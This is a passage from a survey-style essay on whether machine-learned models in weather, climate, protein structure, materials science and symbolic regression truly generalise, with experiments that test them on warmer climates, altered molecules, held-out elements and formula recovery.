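More recent work uses weather models to design storms that nobody has observed. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The changed storm turned west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. But a storm in a model may be impossible in the real atmosphere, and one way to check is to make the same changes in a physics-based model. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability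 of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) made this comparison for FuXi and found that small disturbances around cyclones developed in much the same way in both models.

### A warmer world

Climate change will eventually take the whole atmosphere outside the range of the training data, so learning from similar conditions elsewhere may not be enough. Recent warming already affects forecasts. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) tested FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and a learned climate model on years more recent than most of their training data. The models predicted winter land temperatures that were too low and resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier. *WIND* (2026) notes that learned models tend to drift back towards the climate of their training data when a forecast starts from artificially warmed conditions.

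*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of eight learned or partly learned climate models. The models trained on ERA5 data up to 2014 and calculated the state of the atmosphere from given sea temperatures. The organisers did not allow carbon dioxide as an input because its concentration rises steadily, so a network can use it as a clock and memorise when particular events, such as a strong El Niño, occurred.

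Most of the models reproduced the average climate of recent decades more accurately than a conventional physics-based model, although some underestimated the warming trend. The researchers then ran the models with the sea 2 or 4 degrees warmer everywhere. Physical theory predicts that air over the ocean will warm about as much as the water, and air over land will warm more. Three of the models predicted that the land would cool, and two predicted that the land and the ocean would warm about equally. The remaining three were DLESyM, a purely learned model, and two versions of NeuralGCM, which contains physical equations. DLESyM and at least one version of NeuralGCM came fairly close to the physics-based model's results.

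The differences may have partly technical causes. The models need a value for "sea temperature" even over land. In several models this value stayed the same when the sea warmed, while in DLESyM it rose too. Henn and colleagues found that this did not fully explain the results. Still, the models' average accuracy in the known climate was a poor guide to how they behaved in a warmer one.

### Keeping the equations of motion

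NeuralGCM is a hybrid model that solves known equations for large-scale motion and uses a network for processes too small for its grid, such as those in clouds. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025) explains that the network trains on the difference between the equations' result and the ERA5 data. The network therefore does not have to learn how winds carry heat around the globe.

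Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, compared NeuralGCM with conventional climate models in simulations of 36 years:

| Response to warmer seas | NeuralGCM, +2 °C | NeuralGCM, +4 °C | Conventional models, +4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warming near the surface, per degree | 0.97 °C | 0.75 °C | 1.05 °C |
| Increase in global rain and snow, per degree | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.4% |

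With seas 4 degrees warmer, NeuralGCM warmed the air by only 3.0 degrees, compared with 4.2 in the conventional models. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker warming to NeuralGCM's lack of a proper land surface. Nobody has measurements from such a climate, so NeuralGCM can only be compared with other models here.

The errors were more serious higher in the atmosphere. NeuralGCM cooled the tropical stratosphere too much, and it moved the southern jet stream towards the equator, whereas the conventional models moved it towards the pole. In the training data, the surface warmed while the stratosphere cooled. Rising carbon dioxide and falling ozone were the main causes of that cooling, but NeuralGCM received neither as an input. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model probably learned a correlation between surface warming and stratospheric cooling, and wrongly applied it when only the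 sea temperature changed. Building known equations of motion into a model does not prevent this kind of mistake in the part that a network learns.

### Inputs that change less with the climate

The other remedy changes the network's inputs. *Climate-invariant machine learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2024) applies it to networks that represent small-scale processes inside climate models. Earlier networks of this kind had worked at 1 or 2 degrees of warming but made large errors at 4 degrees, and forcing them to conserve energy and mass did not solve the problem.

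One cause is humidity. The maximum amount of water vapour that air can hold rises by about 7% per degree, so in a climate 8 degrees warmer it is roughly 70% higher. Beucler and colleagues therefore replaced the amount of vapour, q, with relative humidity:

relative humidity = q / q_sat

where q_sat is the maximum at that temperature and pressure. Relative humidity stays mostly between 0 and 1 in any climate. They also replaced temperature with a measure of how strongly a parcel of warm, moist air would rise, and rescaled the heat that evaporation carries into the air. As with sin x in place of x, the new inputs turn much of the extrapolation into interpolation.

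The strictest test was to train networks on simulations 4 degrees colder than the present climate and test them on simulations 4 degrees warmer. Beucler and colleagues report that the rescaled networks stayed accurate across climates in three atmospheric models. They measured accuracy "offline", checking each prediction separately without letting the networks drive a simulation. In a running climate model, a network's errors feed back into its later inputs, and *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme* (2025) notes that this can make the simulation unstable in a new climate.

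Here too the researchers supplied the key knowledge themselves, because they knew that relative humidity matters for clouds and changes little with warming.

### Learning some physics without stating a law

Better forecasts do not always obey the relevant physics more closely. In a tropical cyclone, except near the ground, the inward force from low pressure nearly balances the outward forces on the rotating air:

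g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed around it and f represents the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 obey this balance, but the forecasts from the 2025 cyclone experiment violated it within about 200 km of the centre, even when the network had trained on strong cyclones. Sun and colleagues therefore conclude that the missing balance was not the main reason networks trained without strong cyclones failed.

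*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that newer networks reproduce at least one related pattern. WeatherNext 2 predicted the positions of cyclones better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but its strongest winds were too weak. After the researchers adjusted for such errors in strength, low pressure and strong wind were related much as they were in the reference data. Training scored each variable and location separately, so the scoring did not directly require this relation.

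These networks have therefore learned some physical relationships that apply beyond individual past weather maps. As in the experiments on simulated planets, however, the researchers already knew which equations to check. None of the tests required a network to produce an equation, so even perfect forecasts in a warmer climate would not have produced a readable one. For the same reason, the failures do not show that readable formulas cannot be found. Researchers have found some for cloud cover and ocean eddies by other methods.

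Physics-based models, too, rely partly on tuned formulas rather than laws. The equations of motion remain valid in a warmer climate, but the tuned formulas for clouds and turbulence may not. Beucler and colleagues count such formulas among the largest sources of uncertainty in climate models.

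## Tests of models of proteins, molecules and materials

Physicists know the equations of quantum mechanics that govern atoms, but solving them for a whole protein takes far too much computing. Biologists and chemists therefore use neural networks fitted to data to predict the shapes of molecules and the energies of materials. Researchers can test such a network by altering a molecule in a way whose effect a chemist can foresee, then checking whether the network predicts that effect.

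### What a structure predictor takes in and gives out

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most chains fold into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2 predicts this shape from the amino acid sequence and an alignment, which is a table of related sequences with matching positions lined up. If two positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one often goes with a compensating mutation at the other, so positions in the alignment that change together across species are probably neighbours. The network can also use templates, which are known structures of similar proteins. It returns coordinates for the atoms and a confidence score for each part of the structure.

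Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom, are newer networks that also accept other molecules and predict the structure of the whole complex. The other molecule is often a ligand, a small molecule that binds to the protein, as most drugs do.

A correct structure is not an account of folding. At temperature T, the share of time that a protein spends in shape i is proportional to

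e^(−Gᵢ/kT)

where Gᵢ is the free energy of the shape and k is Boltzmann's constant. A theory of folding would give these energies for any sequence, and so would also predict what a mutation or a change of temperature does. Binding likewise depends on the difference in free energy between the bound and unbound states. Structure predictors usually return a single shape instead, which *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* calls the dominant conformation. As with the seven methods for planetary orbits in Newton's time, a correct answer does not reveal whether the method behind it is right.

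### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested the four co-folding models on CDK2, an enzyme that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. Positively charged amino acids in the enzyme's pocket help to hold ATP's negatively charged tail. The researchers replaced all eleven amino acids that touch ATP. In one version they used glycine, the smallest amino acid, in another the bulky and oily phenylalanine, and in a third the amino acid that differed most from each original in size and polarity. They also altered the ligands, replacing ATP's tail with positively charged groups and adding methyl groups to glucose, which make it larger and less able to form hydrogen bonds with its enzyme.

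To check their expectations, they simulated the motion of the atoms and measured how often the ligand stayed bound:

| Alteration | Bound in the simulation | Co-folding predictions |
|---|---|---|
| CDK2 and ATP, unaltered | 61% | All four models put ATP in its pocket |
| Pocket of glycine | 42% | All four left ATP in much the same position |
| Pocket of phenylalanine | 0% | Two left ATP entirely inside the pocket |
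| Pocket of dissimilar amino acids | 0% | ATP stayed in the original site |
| Positive groups on ATP | 0% | Two moved it partly out at the highest charge, two hardly at all |
| One methyl group on glucose | 81% | Only Chai-1 moved it out |
| Two methyl groups on glucose | 6% | Chai-1 kept it out, and the others had moved it only slightly or gradually |

The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because ATP remained bound 42% of the time in the simulation, down from 61%. The results for phenylalanine and for dissimilar amino acids are much more damaging, and some of those predictions contained overlapping atoms. Masters and colleagues credit Chai-1 with responding correctly to the first methyl group on glucose, but in their simulation the modified glucose usually stayed bound. The simulations rely on approximate formulas for the forces between atoms, so they are a check against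 established physics rather than experiment.

Because CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, the researchers repeated the pocket tests on the enzyme MEK1 with an inhibitor, a complex the models had not been trained on. Three of the models placed the inhibitor correctly in the unaltered protein and kept it there after every alteration. The researchers also gave AlphaFold 3 altered versions of 285 complexes from a standard test collection. More than half of the ligands that it had placed correctly stayed in the same position. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, the share with the ligand in its original position fell from 78% to between 42% and 52%, depending on the alteration.

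The inputs may be part of the explanation. Masters and colleagues point out that a search for relatives of the altered protein probably finds the same sequences and templates as before, so most of the network's input does not change. The training structures also show ligands that did bind, so they contain little information about failure to bind, and a co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere.

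### Accuracy and similarity to the training data

Researchers often test structure predictors with a time split: they train on structures published before a certain date and test on later ones. But a structure from 2023 may be nearly identical to one from 2019. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, measured how much this matters. They collected 2,600 complexes published after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and a fourth model, Protenix. For each complex they looked for the most similar one in the training data, using a score from 0 to 100:

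similarity = pocket overlap × ligand overlap

Pocket overlap is the share of the binding pocket that the two complexes have in common. Ligand overlap compares the volume and chemical features of the two ligands as they sit in the pocket. A prediction counted as a success if the ligand's atoms were typically within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions and most distances between ligand and protein were accurate.

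For all four models, success rates rose with similarity. An average over all the ligands does not show this, because 75% of them had a similarity above 50. AlphaFold 3 had placed about 81% of ligands correctly on PoseBusters, a popular collection, but 87% of the complexes in it have a similarity above 50.

The unfamiliar complexes might have been physically harder to predict, so the researchers also tested them with a conventional docking program that places ligands using a physics-based score. Given the protein's true shape and the location of its pocket, the program did about equally well at every level of similarity. This rules out greater physical difficulty as the main cause. It does not make docking the better method in practice, because the true shape is not known in advance. When the program used AlphaFold 3's predicted protein shapes instead, its accuracy also fell for unfamiliar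 complexes.

The researchers also tested an even simpler method, which copied the ligand's position from the most similar training complex and adjusted it slightly. For familiar complexes, this came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy when they judged only the ligand's position. AlphaFold 3 modelled the pocket well in 92% of all complexes, so its errors were mostly in predicting new ligand positions in familiar pockets.

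More training data did not clearly help. Boltz-2, a successor to Boltz-1, was trained on over 25,000 additional structures, so more of the test complexes resembled its training data. But on complexes with the same level of similarity, it did no better than Boltz-1. A version of Boltz-1 with physics-inspired corrections produced far fewer impossible structures, but its accuracy depended just as much on similarity. The models did better with ligands that had more than 100 close analogues in the training data, often in many different pockets. This fits the experiments on video generators, in which more combinations of familiar objects helped but simply adding more data had not.

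Boltz-2 also predicts how strongly a ligand binds. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) describes a comparison in which it ranked a true binder above a non-binder about 75% of the time, against 58% to 65% for docking. However, its scores hardly responded to changes in the ligand's position or in the amino acids of the binding site. The same review mentions a counter-argument by Xi Chen, who found a ligand whose measurements for two proteins had been swapped in Boltz-2's training data. Boltz-2 did not reproduce the error, which Chen takes as a sign that it had learned physics. The case does show that Boltz-2 was not just repeating its training data, but correct measurements of similar ligands could have outweighed the wrong ones without the model having learned any physics.

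Several newer systems are reported to be more accurate. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports that ESMFold2, Protenix-v2 and OpenDDE beat AlphaFold 3 on its benchmarks, but these measure accuracy, not how the models respond to altered chemistry. Genesis (2026), which developed the system Pearl, argues that Pearl's results reflect generalisation because the protein structure used as a template is newer than the training data. Škrinjar and colleagues' results show why the structure's date alone can't establish generalisation.

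### Proteins that switch folds

Some proteins have two stable folds. In the bacterial protein RfaH, one end of the chain changes from a pair of helices to a barrel of flat strands when the protein binds to the machinery that copies genes into RNA. A model that had learned the energies of different shapes should predict both folds.

Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, combined more than 280,000 predictions from versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. Even for proteins that were probably in the training data, the success rate for predicting fold switching was 35%, and the researchers traced some of the successes to memorised structures. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, used CFold, which has AlphaFold 2's architecture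 but was trained on fewer known structures, to test alternative folds that were not in the network's training data. They too attribute some of AlphaFold 2's successes to its training set.

Related proteins in the training data can even mislead a model. The human protein BCCIP comes in two forms with completely different folds, one of which was in AlphaFold 3's training data. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* uses BCCIP as an example of how AlphaFold struggles when a protein's relatives fold differently. *Fold-switching proteins* reports that predictors can miss a protein's second fold even when the sequence alignment clearly contains evidence for it, so missing information does not always explain the failure.

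In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) tried much heavier alterations, replacing between 5% and 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins with the most disruptive substitutions they could choose. With 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the original overall fold for the average single-chain protein. It did the same for 15 fold-switching proteins, although the mutations targeted the regions that experiments have linked to switching. With 20% of the amino acids replaced, AlphaFold 3's average confidence was 0.62, above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a confident prediction.

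Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory, so their real shapes are unknown. Natural proteins often keep the same fold with far more than 40% of their amino acids changed, but evolution has removed the changes that ruin the fold. Feldman and colleagues chose changes intended to disrupt it. They suggest that AlphaFold 3 relies on memorised structures. Yet the results were about the same for proteins with and without similar sequences in the training data, so AlphaFold 3 may be relying on the alignment instead. Predictions from ESMFold, a network that uses no alignment, changed much more sharply than AlphaFold 3's when 20% to 40% of the amino acids were different.

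Comparing predictions with measured structures avoids some of this uncertainty. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predictions from AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 with measurements of how much single mutations deform proteins. The predictions matched the measurements only to a limited degree, and they matched least well for the mutations that deformed the structure most.

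### The case for a learned energy function

The best-known evidence that AlphaFold learned some physics comes from *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022). Roney and Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold 2 a protein's sequence and a decoy, a candidate structure that might be right or wrong, but no alignment. AlphaFold 2's confidence was a good guide to how close each decoy was to the true structure. They concluded that the network had learned an energy function, a rule that gives better structures lower values. On this view, AlphaFold can judge a structure without an alignment but needs one to search among the many possible structures.

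Later work supports a narrower version of this claim. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* reports that AlphaFold's scores correlate with how strongly various protein segments bind to LC8, a protein with many partners. According to the paper, the network did learn an energy function, but this function probably resembles the natural one only near its lowest points, where the stable structures are. The paper adds that mixing different kinds of proteins in one dataset can hide such correlations, because each kind follows its own trend.

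These findings are compatible with the mutation tests, because ranking structures for one natural sequence is a different task from predicting how a change in the sequence alters stability, and a network could do the first well and the second badly. A physical energy function would do both. The function AlphaFold learned seems to work only within limits that nobody wrote down when the network learned it, and researchers are now finding those limits by experiment. Škrinjar and colleagues nevertheless credit AlphaFold 2 with generalising to difficult proteins that had no relatives among the known structures. They attribute this to the evidence in billions of protein sequences, and note that co-folding models have no comparable source of information about ligands.

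### Leaving out an element

Materials scientists have tested networks on a wider range of splits. A common task is to predict a crystal's formation energy, its energy relative to the pure elements. The reference values come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way to solve the equations of quantum mechanics. In a random split, researchers choose the test materials at random, so most of them closely resemble materials in the training set. To make the test harder, researchers can hold out every material that contains a given element, has a given crystal symmetry or belongs to a cluster of similar structures.

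Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests in which they left out such groups. These are results for ALIGNN, a neural network that represents a crystal as atoms joined by bonds, on a database of 146,000 materials:

| Materials in the test set | R² for formation energy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 0.996 |
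| All with one detailed type of symmetry | Above 0.95 in every test |
| All resembling one structural prototype | Above 0.95, except 0.86 for one group |
| All containing one element | Above 0.95 in 85% of tests |

Li and colleagues argue that most of these tests, which seem to show widespread extrapolation, really measured interpolation. A slight stretch moves a cubic crystal into another symmetry class, so a training set with all the cubic crystals left out still contains near-copies of them. Elements are similar to one another too. ALIGNN describes an atom by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so its description of iron falls between those of manganese and cobalt. A language model that received each element's name as a separate token did worst in most of the element tests. The orbit network had much the same problem with its 7,000 unrelated bins.

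Predictions were poor when hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen was left out of the training data, and R² was sometimes below zero. Compounds of these elements follow different chemical trends from the rest. In one test without magnesium, 76% of the magnesium compounds fell in regions that the training materials covered well. In the corresponding test without oxygen, 87% of the oxygen compounds fell outside such regions, and R² for these compounds was close to zero. The researchers identified the regions on a two-dimensional map of the network's internal representations. Such maps lose information, as Balestriero and colleagues showed with cubes. They did not perfectly separate good predictions from bad ones here, but errors tended to be larger where training materials were sparse.

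More data sometimes made the failures worse. When the researchers increased the number of hydrogen-free training materials from 10,000 to a million, the average error on hydrogen compounds grew about fivefold. Errors on materials like those in training kept falling, so a developer who tested only on a random split of the data would have seen steady improvement.

A chemist could still use ALIGNN's poor predictions to choose promising compounds. The model overestimated the energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds fairly consistently, but its predictions had correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 with the true values.

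### Atoms away from equilibrium

Similar systematic errors appear in interatomic potentials, networks that calculate the forces between atoms so that scientists can simulate materials without running DFT at every step. They contain some physics by design:

E = E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ, and force on atom i = −∂E/∂rᵢ

Each term is one atom's contribution to the total energy E, and the network calculates it from the atom's surroundings. The force on an atom is the negative gradient of E with respect to the atom's position rᵢ, as in mechanics.

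Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, tested three potentials meant for almost any material: M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0. The potentials were trained mostly on calculations in which atoms stay near equilibrium as they settle into a stable arrangement. All three consistently underestimated energies and forces for surfaces, defects and moving atoms, which involve higher energies, as if the springs between the atoms were too soft. In high-temperature simulations of 1,000 compounds, the predicted forces were systematically too weak for more than 90% of them.

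For magnesium ions moving through crystals, the average error in the predicted energy barrier ranged from 0.30 electronvolts with MACE-MP-0 to 0.49 with M3GNet, and most predictions were too low. The rate at which ions cross a barrier depends exponentially on the barrier's height. At room temperature, predicting a barrier 0.30 electronvolts too low makes the predicted rate about 100,000 times too high, so a battery researcher could mistake a poor ion conductor for an excellent one.

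Deng and colleagues removed much of the softening in a material with a single extra DFT calculation away from equilibrium. One calculation was enough because most predictions were wrong by a similar factor. The network had learned the general shape of the energy but underestimated its steepness, and its training data did little to correct this. Aguilar and colleagues also needed a measurement from outside the training range to choose between formulas, but here a quantum-mechanical calculation could supply the missing data. Newer potentials may have less of this problem. *Universal machine learning interatomic potentials poised to supplant DFT* (2025) gives an optimistic assessment of their use for defects in metals and alloys.

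### Useful predictions and designs

Some uses of these models do not require them to be right every time. In drug discovery, a chemist can dock many candidate ligands into a protein structure and test the best ones in the laboratory. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier searches that used AlphaFold 2 structures in this way. They found about as many new ligands, of about the same quality, as searches that used experimental structures, even though AlphaFold 2 structures had seemed worse for reproducing known binding positions.

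Networks can also design proteins. Chai Discovery's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) describes a model, Chai-2, that designed up to 20 antibodies or their smaller relatives for each of 52 targets. About 16% of the designs bound their targets, more than 100 times the rate of earlier computational methods.

General-purpose models can now do some of this work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 used reasoning and ordinary computer code to design small proteins to bind five targets. For one target, it first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote a program to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that fit. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. The Chinese news site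 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design network, though the two figures come from separate experiments.

Unlike a fitted network such as AlphaFold, GPT-6.2 can apply physics and chemistry that people have already written down. But fitted networks supplied sequences and screened the designs, so it is hard to say how much of the success came from that knowledge. Results varied widely by target. The Japanese site oaoage, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists 18 successful designs for the immune protein IL-17A but only one for TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells. It adds that the models remain weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence, and that memorised answers may have raised some of their benchmark scores.

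Designers commonly use co-folding models to select candidates, despite the failures in the mutation tests. Anthropic gives its model Claude a protocol that ranks designs mainly by the confidence of three such models, which together separated good designs from bad ones better than AlphaFold 3 alone. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) warns that these rankings often favour designs that look like typical protein interfaces but contain subtle incompatibilities. Laboratory tests can screen out such designs if enough of the others bind. A drug must also do more than bind, and OpenAI's designs have not yet been tested for stability, safety and whether they act only on their targets.

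## Getting formulas out of data and trained networks

WeatherNext 2 and AlphaFold return predictions that people can use without seeing a formula. A scientist who wants a formula can search for one directly in the measurements, or first fit a network and then look for short formulas that reproduce what its parts do. Both methods depend on symbolic regression.

### How a program evolves a formula

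A symbolic regression program stores each formula as an expression tree. Operations such as × and / sit where the tree branches, and variables and constants sit at the ends. The formula 0.75/r has three nodes: the division sign, the number and r. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes an open-source program, PySR, that improves such trees by imitating evolution:

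1. It starts with many small random formulas, by default 40 populations of 1,000.
2. It draws a few formulas at random from one population and usually picks the best of them as a parent.
3. It copies the parent and makes a random change (a mutation), such as altering a constant, replacing + with × or inserting a new branch. Occasionally it swaps branches between two parents instead.
4. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population. Replacing the oldest, not the worst, helps to keep the search from settling too early on one kind of formula.
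5. After many such changes, it simplifies every formula and adjusts the constants by ordinary numerical optimisation.

The program simplifies formulas only occasionally because it can reach some useful ones by mutating useless ones. For example, x × x − x × x equals zero, but a single mutation turns it into x × x − x × y.

Suppose a physicist gives such a program the inverse-square force from earlier, measured between r = 1 and r = 2 with a typical error of 0.01, and allows only the four operations of arithmetic. The program keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each length:

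| Nodes | Best formula | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.75/r | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1/(r × r) | 0.01 |

Longer formulas can lower the error only slightly, by fitting the noise. To choose from the list, one rule scores each formula by how much it improves on the one before:

score = (ln previous error − ln new error) / number of added nodes

Here 0.75/r scores about 0.35 and 1/(r × r) about 1.2, so the rule selects the correct law.

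The user decides which operations the program may use and what counts as simple. By default, PySR measures complexity by counting the nodes in an expression, but Cranmer notes that a function that looks exotic in fluid dynamics may be common in particle physics. If the physicist had allowed exponentials and sums but no division or powers, the program could not have found the law. Symbolic regression therefore has an inductive bias, as a network does, but a physicist can read and change this one.

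Tests on textbook equations can make finding a formula look easier than it is. In 2020, the program AI Feynman recovered 100 equations from Richard Feynman's lectures on physics. Cranmer objects that the data for these equations include the values of the physical constants, which the original scientists had to find along with the equation. For a test closer to the historical problem, Khoo, Yang and colleagues gave AI Feynman the Rudolphine tables, Kepler's own tables of planetary positions (*Celestial Machine Learning*, 2023). The program found the elliptical orbit of Mars, but in some experiments the researchers first transformed the angles or narrowed the search.

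### Choosing terms from a list

A faster method starts from a list of candidate terms. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, call theirs SINDy, for "sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics". It looks for the governing equation of a changing system and assumes that each rate of change is a weighted sum of terms from the list, or library:

dx/dt = ξ₁ + ξ₂x + ξ₃y + ξ₄x² + ξ₅xy + …

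The program estimates dx/dt from the measurements and finds the weights ξ that fit best. It sets every weight below a chosen threshold to zero, refits the others, and repeats until the set of terms with nonzero weights stops changing. "Sparse" means few terms remain.

One of their examples is a damped oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring that gradually comes to rest. With two variables and all products up to the fifth power, the library has 21 terms. SINDy kept two of them in each equation:

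dx/dt = −0.1015x + 2.0027y

dy/dt = −1.9990x − 0.0994y

The true weights are −0.1, 2, −2 and −0.1. For the chaotic Lorenz system, with three variables and 56 candidate terms, SINDy found all seven correct terms, and its weights were within 0.03% of the true ones.

The library is a strong assumption, although Brunton and colleagues write that SINDy assumes nothing about the form of the equations except that they have few terms. According to *Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018), SINDy can identify the equations provided the researcher has measured the right variables and the library can express the true equation. *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (2019) adds that the choice of library typically reflects some knowledge of the system.

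A researcher can't safely include every possible term in the library. For a linear system with three variables, SINDy found the correct equations when the library stopped at second or third powers, but adding fourth and fifth powers led to errors. The variables in that system decay exponentially, and combinations of high powers of one decaying quantity can approximate another that decays at a different rate.

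The most ambitious test in the 2015 work was on fluid flow past a cylinder. Above a certain speed, the wake begins to shed vortices at regular intervals. According to Brunton and colleagues, researchers took about 15 years to identify the mathematical type of this transition, which involves cubic terms, and another 15 to explain how cubic terms can arise when the Navier–Stokes equations contain only quadratic ones. Given simulated flow data, SINDy produced a model with only quadratic terms, much like the 2003 model that had settled the question.

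The researchers had already done much of the work, so this is less impressive than it sounds. The simulation describes each moment with 292,500 numbers, which they reduced to three variables, x, y and z. A standard statistical method gave them the first two. The third, which tracks how the average flow changes, came from the same 2003 study that had explained the cubic terms.

SINDy also needed data on how the wake approaches its steady rhythm. When the researchers left out those data, it returned cubic terms. Once the wake has settled, z is almost equal to x² + y², so the quadratic term xz and the cubic term x(x² + y²) have almost the same value. The same problem arises with the planet on a circular orbit, whose motion fits two different forces equally well.

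### Fitting a network first

Searching for a formula directly in the data becomes impractical when there are many variables. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) gave a symbolic regression program the positions of six bodies that attracted one another by an inverse-square force. The program returned a long formula that made no physical sense and fitted the data badly.

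Their alternative begins with a graph network, which treats bodies as points joined by lines. It consists of two smaller networks, φₑ and φᵥ, that train together:

message from body j to body i: eᵢⱼ = φₑ(body i, body j)

acceleration of body i = φᵥ(body i, sum of the messages to i)

After training, symbolic regression fits one formula to φₑ and another to φᵥ. Fitting them separately makes the search far smaller. If each function requires trying a billion candidates, the total is two billion, instead of the 10¹⁸ needed to try every pair.

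The design resembles Newtonian mechanics, in which forces from several bodies add up, but a message does not have to be a force. In the basic version, each message consists of 100 numbers, and the network can spread the information over all of them. Cranmer and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the size of the messages, which pushes most of the 100 numbers close to zero. In another version, they limited each message to as many numbers as there are dimensions of space.

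They give a mathematical reason why such short messages should contain forces. Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of bodies. Two neighbours together must then produce the sum of the accelerations that each produces alone:

φᵥ(e₁ + e₂) = φᵥ(e₁) + φᵥ(e₂)

Only a linear function behaves like this. If a message also has as many components as a force, φᵥ is invertible, and the message must equal the force, apart from a rotation or stretching of the axes.

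The experiments largely bear this out. The team simulated four kinds of force (springs, electric charges, and attractions proportional to 1/r and 1/r²) in two and three dimensions, which makes eight systems:

| Form of the messages | R² between messages and true forces | Force laws recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers, no penalty | 0.000 to 0.036 | 0 of 8 |
| 100 numbers, penalty on size | 0.977 to 1.000, but near 0 for charges | 6 of 8 |
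| Two or three numbers only | 0.947 to 1.000 | 8 of 8 |

The networks in the first row predicted accelerations about as well as the others. For the 1/r force in two dimensions, the error was 0.077 without the penalty and 0.079 with it. A physicist could not have told from held-out data which of the two networks could yield a formula.

For the same 1/r force, these are some of the formulas that the search found for the larger component of the message. The mass of the attracting body is m₂, and Δx and Δy are the distances to it along the two axes:

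| Length | Formula | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −34.8Δx/r² | 31.17 |
| 10 | −15.6m₂Δx/r² | 7.93 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 2.48 |
| 16 | (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 0.47 |
| 18 | (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 0.42 |

The scoring rule selects the formula of length 16, which has the correct form, but the scores can be close. For the inverse-square force, −142m₂Δy/r³ scores slightly better than a longer formula with both components, even though the shorter formula's error is almost nine times as large. The shorter formula does depend correctly on mass and distance.

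The team also made the search easier by giving it the distance r directly as an input. Vafa and colleagues' transformer had no separate part that calculated the force between two bodies, which may be one reason symbolic regression produced no sensible formula from its predictions.

### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem without a known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, which hold galaxies together. Cosmologists want to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is, from the properties of the halos nearby. The data came from a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos. For a halo of mass M, with neighbours of mass Mⱼ at distance dⱼ, the method gave the excess density as

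δ = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃M), where e is the sum over neighbours of (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆dⱼ)^C₇)

The average error was 0.088, against 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand.

The new formula has seven fitted constants, C₁ to C₇, and looks obscure, but it is easier to understand once you know that the exponent C₇ is about 20. A number raised to the twentieth power goes from negligible to enormous over a short distance, so each neighbour counts almost fully up to a certain distance and hardly at all beyond it. The hand-designed formula does nearly the same thing: it adds up the mass within a fixed radius. Part of the improvement may come simply from fitting the radius to the data.

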